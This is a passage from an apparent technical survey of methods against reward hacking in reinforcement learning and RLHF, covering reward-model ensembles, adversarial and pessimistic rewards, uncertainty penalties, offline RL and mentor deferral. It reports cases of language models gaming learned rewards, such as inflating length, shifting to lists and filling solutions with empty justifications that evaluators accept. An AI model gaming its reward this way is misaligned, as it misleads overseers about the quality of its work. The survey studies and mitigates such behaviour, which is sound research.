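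Ensembles did better than single reward models. At the largest of the three reward model sizes, summaries chosen by a single model beat the starting model's summaries 85.3% of the time on average, as judged by a still larger reward model. The rate rose to 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately. Both ensembles averaged their members' scores, which usually worked as well as the more cautious rules or better. Taking the minimum score did worse overall.

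The cautious rules also require the models to share a zero point, which comparisons don't provide. To fix this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training term that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

But in reinforcement learning, even the ensembles with separate pretraining failed to stop several kinds of reward hacking. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were in list format. After training against an ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's responses were. Training on human preferences doubled the length of summaries and led the model to copy longer passages from the source. Training for factual consistency produced shorter summaries that left out numbers, which made the summaries harder to contradict. The members of each ensemble all gave higher rewards for these changes.

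A penalty on disagreement does little about such errors, even if the disagreement grows. If five reward models add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for every 100 words, their scores at 1,000 words range from 8 to 12, a spread ten times as wide as at 100 words. But all five models reward length, so the lowest score still rises with length. The average minus the standard deviation also rises, unless the standard deviation has a weight above about 7. A variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ does eventually reverse the trend, at 5,000 words.

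Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation moves a policy away from that boundary, into regions where all the models in the ensemble may extrapolate in the same wrong way. This also weakens some of the evidence from *Pessimism's Paradox* in the previous section. Its ensemble consists of three copies of one 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on resampled comparisons, so it probably misses errors that come from the shared pretraining.

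More varied evaluators don't necessarily solve the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on grade-school mathematics without showing it the correct answers. An evaluator model read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed, and the solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

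The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model in training and three frozen models from other developers. The reward became smoother, but the late collapse still happened, because the model found empty justifications that most of the evaluators accepted. They didn't try using the lowest of the four rewards instead. Averaging log-probabilities is already fairly cautious, though. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 31%.

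### Searching for the least favourable reward

Nothing in the training of an ensemble pushes any member to give very long answers a low score. An adversarial method looks for a reward function that does, provided it still fits the human comparisons. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, choose the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\,\min_r\,\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y_0)\big] - \eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_0) + \mathcal{L}(r)\Big\}$$

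where $y$ is the policy's response, $y_0$ comes from a baseline such as the preferred responses in the data, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, and $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the average loss of the reward on the comparisons. The inner minimum picks a reward that makes the policy look bad compared with the baseline, but a reward that contradicts the raters pays for it through $\mathcal{L}(r)$. This replaces the hard confidence set of Zhan and colleagues with a gradual penalty.

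In the earlier chatbot example, with ordinary answers as the baseline and no KL term, suppose a chatbot always gives one kind of answer. The inner minimum is then reached by fitting the reward as if $\eta N$ of the votes for that kind of answer had gone the other way, where $N$ is the total number of comparisons. With two changed votes, worked steps drop from 73 to 71 wins in 100 comparisons with ordinary answers and score 0.90 above them. Flattery drops from 4 to 2 wins in 5 and scores 0.41 below them. In the theory, $\eta$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so with more data the number of changed votes grows but their share of the total falls.

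Solving a maximum and a minimum together is awkward for large networks. Liu and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the set of possible rewards, the order of the two doesn't matter. For any fixed reward, the best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to $\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. The reward is therefore $\beta\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_0(y|x)\big)$ plus a constant for each prompt. Substituting this into the objective removes the reward and leaves a loss for the policy alone:

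$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) \;-\; \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y_0|x)\big]$$

The first part is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The second part trains the policy to imitate the baseline. Pessimism about the reward thus takes the form of ordinary imitation, which is easy to add.

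In a small example from the paper, there are three possible responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the only data is one comparison in which a rater preferred $a$ to $b$. DPO pushes the probability of $b$ to zero but doesn't determine how to divide the rest between $a$ and $c$, so it may give half to $c$, the worst of the three. Adding the imitation term moves all the probability to $a$.

Like that of Zhan and colleagues, the guarantee is relative to policies that the comparisons cover, so it may not protect a starting model that was already good at something they barely cover. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) shows that one unlucky comparison can then make the model stop giving a good response. In its example, which has three responses, the starting model is already the best available policy, but DPO with the imitation term has at least a 10% chance of making it worse by more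 than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They also prove that staying close to the starting model doesn't make training pessimistic enough when the comparisons came from some other model. DPO and a version of it with a chi-squared penalty can favour a bad response that won by luck, even when the best response makes up over half the data. Their method, POWER-DL, combines a least-favourable reward with labels that change during training until unreliable comparisons hardly affect the policy. It scored up to 13 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of chatbot answers. How far such labels should override people's choices is a judgement call, since some surprising comparisons are correct.

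### Optimising a pessimistic reward without a KL penalty

Liu and colleagues keep a KL penalty, which limits how far the policy can go even where the reward is sound. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, drop it. Their method, PET, fine-tunes an ordinary reward model by repeating three steps:

1. Draw 64 responses to each prompt from the starting model and keep the one with the highest score.
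2. Lower that response's score relative to a response from a reference policy.
3. Adjust the reward model so that it still predicts the human comparisons well.

A response loses its high score if no comparison supports it, but keeps most of that score if it resembles responses that raters preferred. The developers can then optimise a policy on the new reward model in the usual way.

Xu and colleagues tested PET on summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model. A larger language model judged whether each summary was better than one written by a person. With best-of-64 selection, PET raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%. The gain was larger with 16 samples, from 28.4% to 38.2%, and smaller with 128, from 34.2% to 36.8%.

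They also trained policies with PPO, with and without a KL penalty. The starting model's win rate was 25.6%.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward led to a collapse. The pessimistic reward produced a good policy despite a divergence of 114 from the starting model, so a large divergence isn't by itself a sign of reward hacking. Adding a KL penalty to the pessimistic reward made the policy worse. But the practical gain was small, because the standard recipe of an ordinary reward and a KL penalty scored only 0.6 points lower. PET had a clearer lead at writing positive film reviews, where it scored 98.3 and the best alternative scored 95.0.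 The true reward in that task measured only how positive the text was, so it couldn't penalise odd writing.

The theory doesn't explain the PPO result. The guarantee covers policies that pick the best of $n$ samples, and picking the best of 64 moves a policy at most 3.2 nats from the model that produced the samples. PPO moved the policy much further, to responses that probably never came up during the fine-tuning. The pessimistic reward still worked there, but only on small models and two tasks.

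Dropping the KL term can also leave different kinds of answer tied for the highest reward. In the chatbot example, PET's objective lowers the reward of whichever kind of answer scores highest. The reward for flattery therefore falls from 1.39 until it ties with the reward for worked steps, and then both fall together, to 0.92 if the total pressure is worth two votes. The safest policy would give worked steps 79% of the time, but any mix of the two tied answers earns the same reward, so maximising the reward alone does not favour that policy. Liu and colleagues' proof avoids this problem because a KL penalty makes the best policy for each reward unique.

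### Measuring how typical a response is

Eisenstein and colleagues suggested looking for uncertainty measures that respond to distance from the training data. *From Curiosity to Caution* uses such a measure by reversing an exploration technique. Curious agents get a bonus in states where a network makes poor predictions, because these suggest that the state is new. The method, called caution, instead subtracts the prediction error from the reward.

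It uses two networks. The target is the first part of the reward model, which turns a prompt and response into a list of internal features. A smaller network learns to predict those features from responses that the language model typically gives, which requires no human labels. Best-of-N then selects the response with the highest value of

$$R(x,y) - \lambda\,\big\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\big\rVert^2$$

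where $T$ is the target's features and $P$ is the prediction. Unlike Huang and colleagues' inference-time pessimism, which limits how common any response can become, this penalises each response individually.

The researchers trained the predictor on answers to grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K). They tested it on new problems of that kind, on harder mathematics (MATH-500), and on varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table shows accuracy when choosing from 512 responses generated by a 3-billion-parameter model.

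| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Highest reward minus prediction error | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Lowest prediction error, ignoring the reward | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

Adding the penalty worked better than using the reward model alone in all three cases. But on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, ignoring the reward and taking the most typical response worked better still, and on GSM8K the reward added less than a point. So most of the improvement came from relying less on the reward model, and there is little evidence that the penalty picked out the model's errors while keeping what it got right. A penalty of this kind is most useful when the reward model ranks familiar responses well. If it ranks them badly, the best penalty weight is so large that the reward no longer affects which response is chosen.

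Favouring typical responses introduces its own bias. In one example, the response that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was a long, wrong solution that left out the required answer format. Caution moved it to 996th and moved a short, correct solution in the right format from 976th to first. Some of the gain may therefore come from favouring the usual format, which happens to go with correct answers on these tests. Caution would also lower the score of a correct solution that used an unusual method.

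The choice of networks also affects the results. Predicting the features of a random network, as the original exploration technique does, raised GSM8K accuracy to at most 74.9%. Among predictors of the reward model's features, those that fitted the features better were worse at selecting responses. The larger predictors had about half the error of the smaller ones, but accuracy with 512 responses was 78.4% to 80.2% for the larger predictors and 81.3% to 82.2% for the smaller ones. A predictor that generalises well also predicts the features of unfamiliar responses, so its error no longer distinguishes them from familiar ones. The predictor with the lowest training loss is therefore not necessarily the best at selection.

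### Rewards learned from demonstrations

When an agent infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, the demonstrations say little about states the expert never visited. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CLARE*, call the resulting mistakes reward extrapolation error. Their method uses a small set of expert records, a larger set of mixed quality, and a learned model of the environment. It alternates between improving the policy inside the model and updating the reward to minimise

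$$Z\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\big[r\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[r\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{all data}}\big[b\,r\big] + Z\,\mathbb{E}\big[r^2\big]$$

The first term lowers the reward of whatever the policy does in the model, much as COMBO lowers Q-values. The next two terms raise the reward of expert records and of other records with a positive weight $b(s,a)$. The constant $Z$ balances the increases and decreases, and the last term, simplified here, keeps rewards from growing without limit.

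A record's weight depends on how well the environment model predicts it, which CLARE, like MOPO, measures by the largest predicted spread. CLARE takes the upward push away from expert records with a large spread and divides it evenly among all records with a small spread. If 1,000 of 5,000 expert records are hard to predict, a fifth of the expert records' push goes to well-predicted records, including ones where a robot was moving at random.

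CLARE did well when expert data was scarce. With 5,000 expert transitions and 5,000 random ones, it scored 2,874 on the two-legged walker, while the next best method scored 257. With 10,000 expert transitions for HalfCheetah, it beat the other methods but scored less than half as much as the expert. These results show that a cautious learned reward can guide a policy well, but not that CLARE can detect a wrong reward, because, like MOPO, it measures uncertainty about the environment.

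### Disagreement between people

The people who provide ratings are another source of information about where a reward is doubtful. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines their disagreement with disagreement among value estimates. The agent chooses the action with the highest

$$\frac{\mu(s,a)}{1+\lambda\big(\alpha\,\sigma_m(s,a)+\beta\,\sigma_h(s,a)\big)}$$

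where $\mu$ is the average of several Q-value estimates, $\sigma_m$ is their standard deviation, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the annotators' ratings.

Division reduces positive values but raises negative ones towards zero, a drawback that subtraction doesn't have. If an uncertain action is worth −10 and the denominator is 2, its score is −5, so the agent prefers it to a well-understood action worth −6. The proof that scores fall as uncertainty rises applies only to positive values.

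The main result is a 93.6% reduction in visits to trap squares in small grid worlds, where entering a trap earns proxy reward but the designer doesn't want the agent to do it. This is weak evidence because the three annotators were programs, and Singha wrote one of them to give erratic ratings at exactly the trap squares, so the uncertainty signal revealed the traps' locations to the agent. The paper also gives two incompatible sets of counts for the last 100 episodes on the 10-by-10 grid: 10 visits against 141, and 274 against about 4,290.

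The agent avoided the traps but still didn't do the task well. On the smallest grid, its true return was −4.0, better than the −19.8 of an ordinary agent but far below the 10 points for reaching the goal. The paper reports a remaining gap of 3.2 between proxy and true return, but its own formula gives 13.1 for the figures it reports, a proxy return of 9.1 and a true return of −4.0. Using human disagreement is still a reasonable idea, and a fair test would use real raters who don't know where the reward is wrong.

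### What each signal detects

The table compares the signals on three kinds of overrated answer. CLARE isn't included because its signal concerns the environment.

| Signal | Unusual answer that reward models score differently | Unusual answer that they all overrate | Common answer that raters overrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of an ensemble | Detects it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Least favourable reward | Detects it | Can detect it, if training finds the answer | Misses it |
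| Error in predicting features | Usually detects it | Can detect it, if its features look unfamiliar | Misses it |
| Disagreement between raters | Has no ratings to use | Has no ratings to use | Detects it only if raters disagree |

The middle column shows where newer methods improve on ensembles. An adversarial search can find a reward that rises with length over the range in the data and falls beyond it, even if no ordinary reward model learned that pattern. A feature predictor can flag a 5,000-word answer without estimating its quality. Both methods also produce false alarms. The search may lower the score of a good answer with few comparisons, and the predictor penalises originality.

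*RewardUQ* (2026) lists other measures of uncertainty, which have similar limits. A Laplace approximation estimates how much the parameters of a single reward model could vary given the data. Other reward models predict a variance along with each score, and this variance reflects noise in people's judgements. It can be high for two equally good answers, because raters split evenly between them, and low for flattery that nearly everyone likes.

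No signal in the table reliably detects a common answer that raters overrate, because the comparisons support the high score. Finding such errors takes evidence from outside the comparisons, though possibly not much. When Rentschler and Roberts showed their evaluator the correct answer for 10% of the training problems, the late collapse disappeared. With 1%, accuracy fell only slightly. Mathematics problems come with answer keys, but for a trait like flattery, designers would have to judge some responses themselves, and their judgements would have to differ from the original raters'.

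## What confinement costs in capability, and how to recover it

Methods that keep an agent away from bad policies also rule out some good ones. The delivery robot that avoids the ramp earns 6 per trip. If the ramp is safe, the robot could earn 10 by using it, so it gives up 4 per trip by avoiding it.

In general, let $\pi^*$ be the best policy and $\Pi$ the set of policies that a method will accept. The agent picks a policy $\hat\pi$ from $\Pi$, and its total loss has two parts:

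$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;=\; \Big[J(\pi^*) - \max_{\pi\in\Pi} J(\pi)\Big] + \Big[\max_{\pi\in\Pi} J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\Big]$$

The first bracket is the capability lost to confinement, and the second is the loss that a faulty reward or imperfect training still causes within the limits. Enlarging $\Pi$ can only reduce the first loss, but it may increase the second, as broader datasets did for agents trained on wrong rewards.

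### How much of the improvement survives

The control tasks of Laidlaw and colleagues allow an estimate of the total loss. The share of the attainable improvement that a penalised policy keeps is

$$\frac{\text{penalised policy} - \text{base policy}}{\text{policy trained on the true reward} - \text{base policy}}$$

where each term is a true reward. In traffic, the chi-squared penalty on states and actions gives $(-1.15+2.28)/(-0.93+2.28)$, or 84%. The table applies the same calculation to every penalty, including two that compare only the states visited.

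| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL on actions | 70% | 1% | −3% | 18% |
| Chi-squared on actions | 73% | 0% | −8% | 14% |
| KL on states | 70% | 21% | 49% | 45% |
| Chi-squared on states | 7% | 16% | 61% | 120% |
| KL on states and actions | 76% | 6% | 81% | 37% |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | 84% | 11% | 86% | 124% |

The best penalty kept 84% of the attainable improvement in traffic, 86% in glucose control and 21% in the pandemic task. Giving up 16% in traffic seems worthwhile, because the agent without a penalty lost about 41 times the attainable improvement. The tradeoff is worse in the pandemic task, where the agent without a penalty lost 1.8 times the attainable improvement and using the best penalty meant giving up 79% of it.

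Shares above 100% mean that training on the true reward didn't find the best policy in the tomato task. It may have missed the best policy in other tasks too, in which case the real shares there are lower. The figures also combine both parts of the loss. Training on the true reward under the same penalty would separate them, since any remaining shortfall could not come from a faulty reward.

These are medians over five runs, which can hide failures. With the KL penalty on states, the median score in traffic was −1.34 but the standard deviation was 22.6, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong.

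### Choosing the penalty weight without the true reward

Each percentage also depends on a penalty weight that the researchers chose by looking at the true reward, which a designer with only a proxy can't do. In a simulator, people could watch the finished policies and reject the obviously bad ones, but they might miss subtler failures.

The weight recommended in the theory is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ standard deviations of the proxy, where $r$ is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. Overestimating $r$ is dangerous because it makes the weight too small. If $r$ is really 0.8, the weight should be 0.6, but a designer who believes it is 0.99 will use 0.14, less than a quarter as much. In the traffic task, cutting the best weight by about that proportion led to almost complete failure.

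Underestimating $r$ is safer, at least in theory. It results in a larger weight, which requires a larger proxy gain for each unit of divergence, so any policy that passes this stricter test also passes the correct one. The designer loses some improvement but keeps the guarantee of doing no worse than the base policy.

One way to estimate $r$ is to have people score a random sample of the base policy's behavior. If 100 scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the proxy, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86, and the lower end gives a weight of 0.70. But this interval assumes well-behaved data. A situation that takes up 0.1% of the base policy's time has a 10% chance of appearing in the sample, and a large enough error there could make the real correlation much lower.

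Designers can also check a policy after training. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the lower bound on the true improvement depends only on $r$, the proxy gain and the divergence. If the bound is above zero, the true reward has improved. Suppose a designer trains four policies with different weights. The gains in the table are in standard deviations.

| Penalty weight | Proxy gain | Chi-squared divergence | Guaranteed true gain, $r = 0.8$ | Guaranteed true gain, $r = 0.6$ |
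|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| High | 0.90 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Medium | 1.30 | 4 | 0.13 | −0.50 |
| Low | 2.00 | 16 | −0.50 | −2.00 |

The designer would keep the second policy under either assumption about $r$. The bound holds for all policies at once, so trying many weights doesn't weaken it. But a trained discriminator estimates the divergence. If the discriminator misses a few rare states that the new policy visits far more often than the base policy does, the estimate will be too low and the guarantee too strong.

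### Offline learning without an uncertainty penalty

Offline learning faces a similar trade-off, which some recent methods try to avoid by dropping the penalty on uncertainty. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) train an agent to do well on average over many plausible models of the environment. The agent remembers the current episode so far, including the rewards, so it can work out which model fits and adapt.

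A two-armed bandit illustrates how pessimism can limit an agent's reward. The known arm gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the dataset contains no record of the other arm. With a large enough penalty, the agent always takes the known arm and collects about 50 in 100 pulls. Suppose an agent without a penalty tries the unknown arm ten times and then settles on the better one. If the unknown arm gives the same reward 10% of the time, this agent collects about 46, which is 4 less than the penalized agent. If it gives the reward 90% of the time, the agent collects about 90, which is 40 more.

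In larger problems, removing the penalty brings back the overestimated values that it was there to prevent. Ni and colleagues reduce them by running the model for much longer. After $H$ simulated steps, the training target is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\,\hat r_j + \gamma^H\, Q(\hat s_H,\hat a_H)$$

where $\hat r_j$ are the rewards that the model predicts. At a discount of 0.99, a Q-value that is 100 too high adds 95 to the target after 5 steps but only 13 after 200. The price is that the model's own errors build up. Their algorithm, NEUBAY, therefore ends a simulated run when its 100 models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. This is the same boundary as MOReL's most permissive setting, but NEUBAY stops there without giving the agent a bad reward. On most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of the runs lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task.

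The table shows what happened when the researchers put a penalty back.

| Benchmark | No penalty | Weight 0.04 | Weight 0.2 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, walking and running | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL, walking and running | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Handling objects | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Ant robot in a maze | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

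Strong penalties clearly lowered average scores, although the researchers had tuned the other settings for the version without a penalty, which favours it in the comparison. The effect also varied widely between datasets. On the medium Hopper data, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. NEUBAY did best with poor data or data that covered a moderate range of behaviour, and it was among the best methods on only 3 of the 15 datasets with narrow coverage of fairly good behaviour. The best conservative methods still had higher averages than NEUBAY on the standard benchmarks, with 83.6 against 80.1 on the D4RL tasks and 73.3 against 64.7 on NeoRL.

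NEUBAY also uses some caution, because it ends simulated runs when disagreement reaches a set level. Lowering that level shortened the runs and reduced its D4RL average to as low as 22.5. The researchers chose two settings for each dataset by testing in the real environment, so this method also leaves designers with a tuning problem.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, draw simulated transitions from ten models, giving more weight to those whose predictions agree better with the agent's current Q-values. Their method, PSPO, averaged 91.2 over 18 D4RL datasets, against 88.2 for the best competitor, and scored highest on 13. They call it free of pessimism because it doesn't penalise uncertainty, but it does penalise KL divergence from the behaviour policy. Removing the KL penalty lowered scores by 5% to 79%, so the results support dropping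 the uncertainty penalty while keeping the KL penalty.

Other recent work keeps the penalty on values. In *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train agents to adapt to new tasks, but they still lower the values of unsupported actions in simulated experience.

### The world corrects a model but not a reward

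These methods assume that the agent receives the right reward, in which case it can learn what it needs to know by acting. A robot that tries the ramp soon learns whether it will fall. But if it leaves a parcel in the rain and triggers the scanner, it still receives a reward of 10, and nothing in its experience shows that the designers would disapprove.

If an agent has several candidate rewards and will never get more evidence about which is right, it has nothing to adapt to. Like the robot in the lava example that planned for the average reward, it ignores its uncertainty and crosses the lava. Exploration can also lose far more reward than in a bandit, where a bad pull loses at most 1.

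Long simulations don't help with this problem either. They rely more on predicted rewards and less on estimated future values, so if the rewards come from a faulty proxy, a longer simulation gives a more accurate estimate of the total proxy reward, not the true one.

PSPO's weighting would be a particularly poor fit for rewards because it favours models that agree with the agent's current value estimates. If it were used to weight candidate rewards, it would favour those that agree with what the agent already expects to earn, but the agent's expectations are not evidence of what the designers want.

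The methods could transfer to settings where some evidence about the true reward arrives during use, such as customer complaints about wet parcels. An agent with memory could learn from a complaint and stop doing what caused it. Designers would still have to include such complaints in its training and accept the harm done before the first complaint.

### Uneven pessimism does more harm than strong pessimism

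According to Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, the amount of pessimism matters less than where it is applied. They study agents that must perform in situations related by a symmetry to the ones they trained on. In their test, a two-jointed robot arm reaches for a target in the centre of a circle. Its shoulder can be anywhere on the circle, but the agent trains with the shoulder at only four points, 90 degrees apart.

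The researchers trained networks to reproduce artificially low Q-values. They lowered the values in the same way at all four points in the symmetric version, and differently across the points in the asymmetric version. The table shows the average return at new positions, where the best possible return is about 1.

| Largest reduction in value | Symmetric | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
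| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

The third row is the fairest comparison, because both networks still performed perfectly at the four training points. In the last row, the asymmetric network also did badly in training, with a return of 0.51, so its low score partly reflects a failure to learn the original task.

The theory behind this covers extremely wide networks. If the low values respect the symmetry and leave a large enough gap between the best action and the rest, the agent acts optimally in the new situations with high probability, however low the values are. Weltevrede and colleagues also construct cases where a much milder but asymmetric reduction is certain to give a worse policy. Uneven errors cause the harm here, as they did with the overestimates van Hasselt and colleagues studied.

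Offline pessimism is usually uneven because it depends on what happened to be recorded. If a robot's dataset has thousands of left turns and few right turns, the agent will avoid right turns, even though one is the mirror image of the other. Designers who know about the symmetry can correct this without making the agent less pessimistic overall. In the arm experiment, the researchers recorded data at only one of the four points and trained the policy to give the same output for rotated versions of each state. With implicit Q-learning and data from a mix of good and poor behaviour, this raised the return at new positions from 0.34 to 0.96, while adding rotated copies to the data instead raised it to 0.68.

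This idea transfers to rewards better than the previous two. If the designers want the same thing in two situations, checking the reward in one also provides evidence about the other, so the set of trusted states grows without new tests. But the symmetry has to hold for the true reward as well as for the physics. Mirroring a road, for example, doesn't change the physics, but it puts the car on the illegal side. So far, the evidence for this idea comes from a single simulated arm with a symmetry that the researchers knew in advance.

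### Does conservative training make later reward hacking worse?

*Pessimism's Paradox* claims that confinement also makes language models trained in two stages more dangerous later. The researchers first used DPO to train a 14-billion-parameter model on comparisons based on another AI model's ratings, with one of three weights for staying close to its starting point. They then trained it on grade-school mathematics problems, with a learned reward from an ensemble of three smaller models, and measured its true performance by the share of correct answers.

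They took the learned reward and the accuracy, divided each by its starting value, took the difference, and summed its positive part over the second stage. A larger total is meant to indicate more reward hacking.

| First-stage weight | Total positive difference | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The total for the most conservative model is almost five times that for the least conservative one. But with only three settings, the totals would come out in increasing order one time in six even if the weight had no effect, so the perfect rank correlation is not statistically significant, although the paper reports that it is.

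The measure is also hard to interpret. The difference was negative for most of the second stage, which by the paper's definition means accuracy had grown more than the learned reward relative to their starting values. In the run with the lowest weight, the difference reached about −3 million, probably because it was calculated by dividing by a starting value close to zero. The total leaves out all negative values, so it doesn't show that the most conservative model ended up worse.

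The measurements don't support the first step of the proposed explanation, that the conservative model loses variety, measured by the entropy of its word choices. The three models had almost the same entropy after the first stage, about 0.81 to 0.82, and the most conservative one gained a little during the second. The paper's proof also contradicts its proposition, which is that entropy falls as the weight rises, by concluding that entropy rises. In fact, a higher weight keeps the model closer to its starting point, which could be either more or less varied.

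The first-stage weight also set the strength of a penalty in the second stage, so the three runs differed in two ways. A better test would hold the second stage fixed and try more first-stage weights with several random seeds. The results so far don't show that conservatism causes reward hacking, but staying close to a starting model doesn't guarantee staying where the reward model is accurate. This reward model was trained on general conversations, and none of the three weights confined the trained policy to responses like those.

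### Deferring to a mentor

A confined agent can recover some capability by asking a mentor for help when it reaches the limits of what it knows. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) analyses an idealised agent that does this. The mentor can be a person or any policy the designers trust.

The agent assigns a probability to each of many world models, which predict both observations and rewards. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches $\beta$, then finds the policy with the highest worst-case value among them. To decide whether to defer to the mentor, it samples one world model and one mentor model from its beliefs and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. For example, if the worst-case value is 0.5,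 the mentor's sampled value is 0.8 and the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers 15% of the time. It always defers if its own worst-case value is zero.

The main safety result concerns any event $E$ that has never happened, such as a robot driving off a ramp. With probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own choice. Here $w_E$ is the prior probability of a world that is identical to the real one until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. Nothing the agent observes before $E$ can distinguish the two worlds, so a pessimistic enough agent always keeps the second one in mind. In that world, causing $E$ is worth nothing, and the agent does something else or asks the mentor. The designers don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it.

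Hypotheses of this kind, which fit all past data and then change, also weakened the KL penalty in later work by Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, where an agent could use one to justify new behaviour. A pessimistic agent assumes the worst of these hypotheses is true, so they deter it from new behaviour.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's policy eventually earns at least as much as the mentor's, while the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero. The agent can even earn more. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between rewards of 1 and 0.5, the agent learns to take the 1 more than half the time. Events that the mentor causes also become precedents, so once the mentor has used the ramp safely, the theorem no longer rules out the agent using it.

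The guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The true world and the true mentor must both be among the models the agent considers, and the rewards it receives must stay above some positive minimum. The performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to get there. Nobody can compute such an agent for a realistic set of models, although approximations may be possible.

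The required pessimism can be extreme. If $w_E$ is one in a million, a 99% assurance requires $\beta = 0.99999999$. A period of acting only on the mentor's choices would help, because it raises the probability of both the true world and its altered copies. The protection can't extend to every new event, since every action is new in some respect, even if only its date. For any given $\beta$, the protection covers events simple enough for $w_E$ to be much larger than $1-\beta$.

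If the reward is faulty, this means the agent probably won't be the first to find a simple way of exploiting it. But the agent isn't protected against exploits that have already occurred. If the mentor has ever left a parcel in the rain and triggered the scanner, the agent has a precedent for doing the same, and the reward that followed gives it a reason to. The comparison with the mentor also uses the reward the agent receives, which may not reflect what the designers want.

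### Choosing which transitions to label

Asking people to judge outcomes, instead of choosing actions, provides evidence about the reward directly. People can't judge millions of transitions, so the question is which ones to show them. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, start from a dataset with no rewards and a limited number of labels. Like Lai and colleagues, they subtract a margin for uncertainty from the learned reward before training an offline agent on it. Under assumptions that make rewards and transitions linear in known features, the agent's loss is at most

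$$\Gamma(\mathcal D) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi^*}}\big[\sigma(s,a)^2\big]}$$

with high probability. The first term depends only on the recorded transitions. The second depends on $\sigma$, the uncertainty about the reward, averaged over what the best policy does, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the margin. Labels can only reduce the second term, and they are most useful where the best policy goes.

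Nobody knows the best policy in advance, so the method, SURE, estimates where it might go and repeats these steps:

1. Fit a cautious reward to the labels collected so far and train a policy on it.
2. Find the recorded transitions with the highest estimated values.
3. Give each unlabelled transition a score that is high if its reward is uncertain and it tends to lead to those high-value transitions.
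4. Ask for the label with the highest score.

Step 3 also gives some weight to how common a transition is in the data, because early value estimates may be wrong.

The table shows how many of the recorded states had to be labeled for the agent to reach 95% of the return it would get if all of them were labeled.

| Task | SURE | Most uncertain first | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20% | 1.96% | 2.25% |
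| Large maze | 0.15% | 2.79% | 2.88% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.71% | 2.49% | 7.06% |

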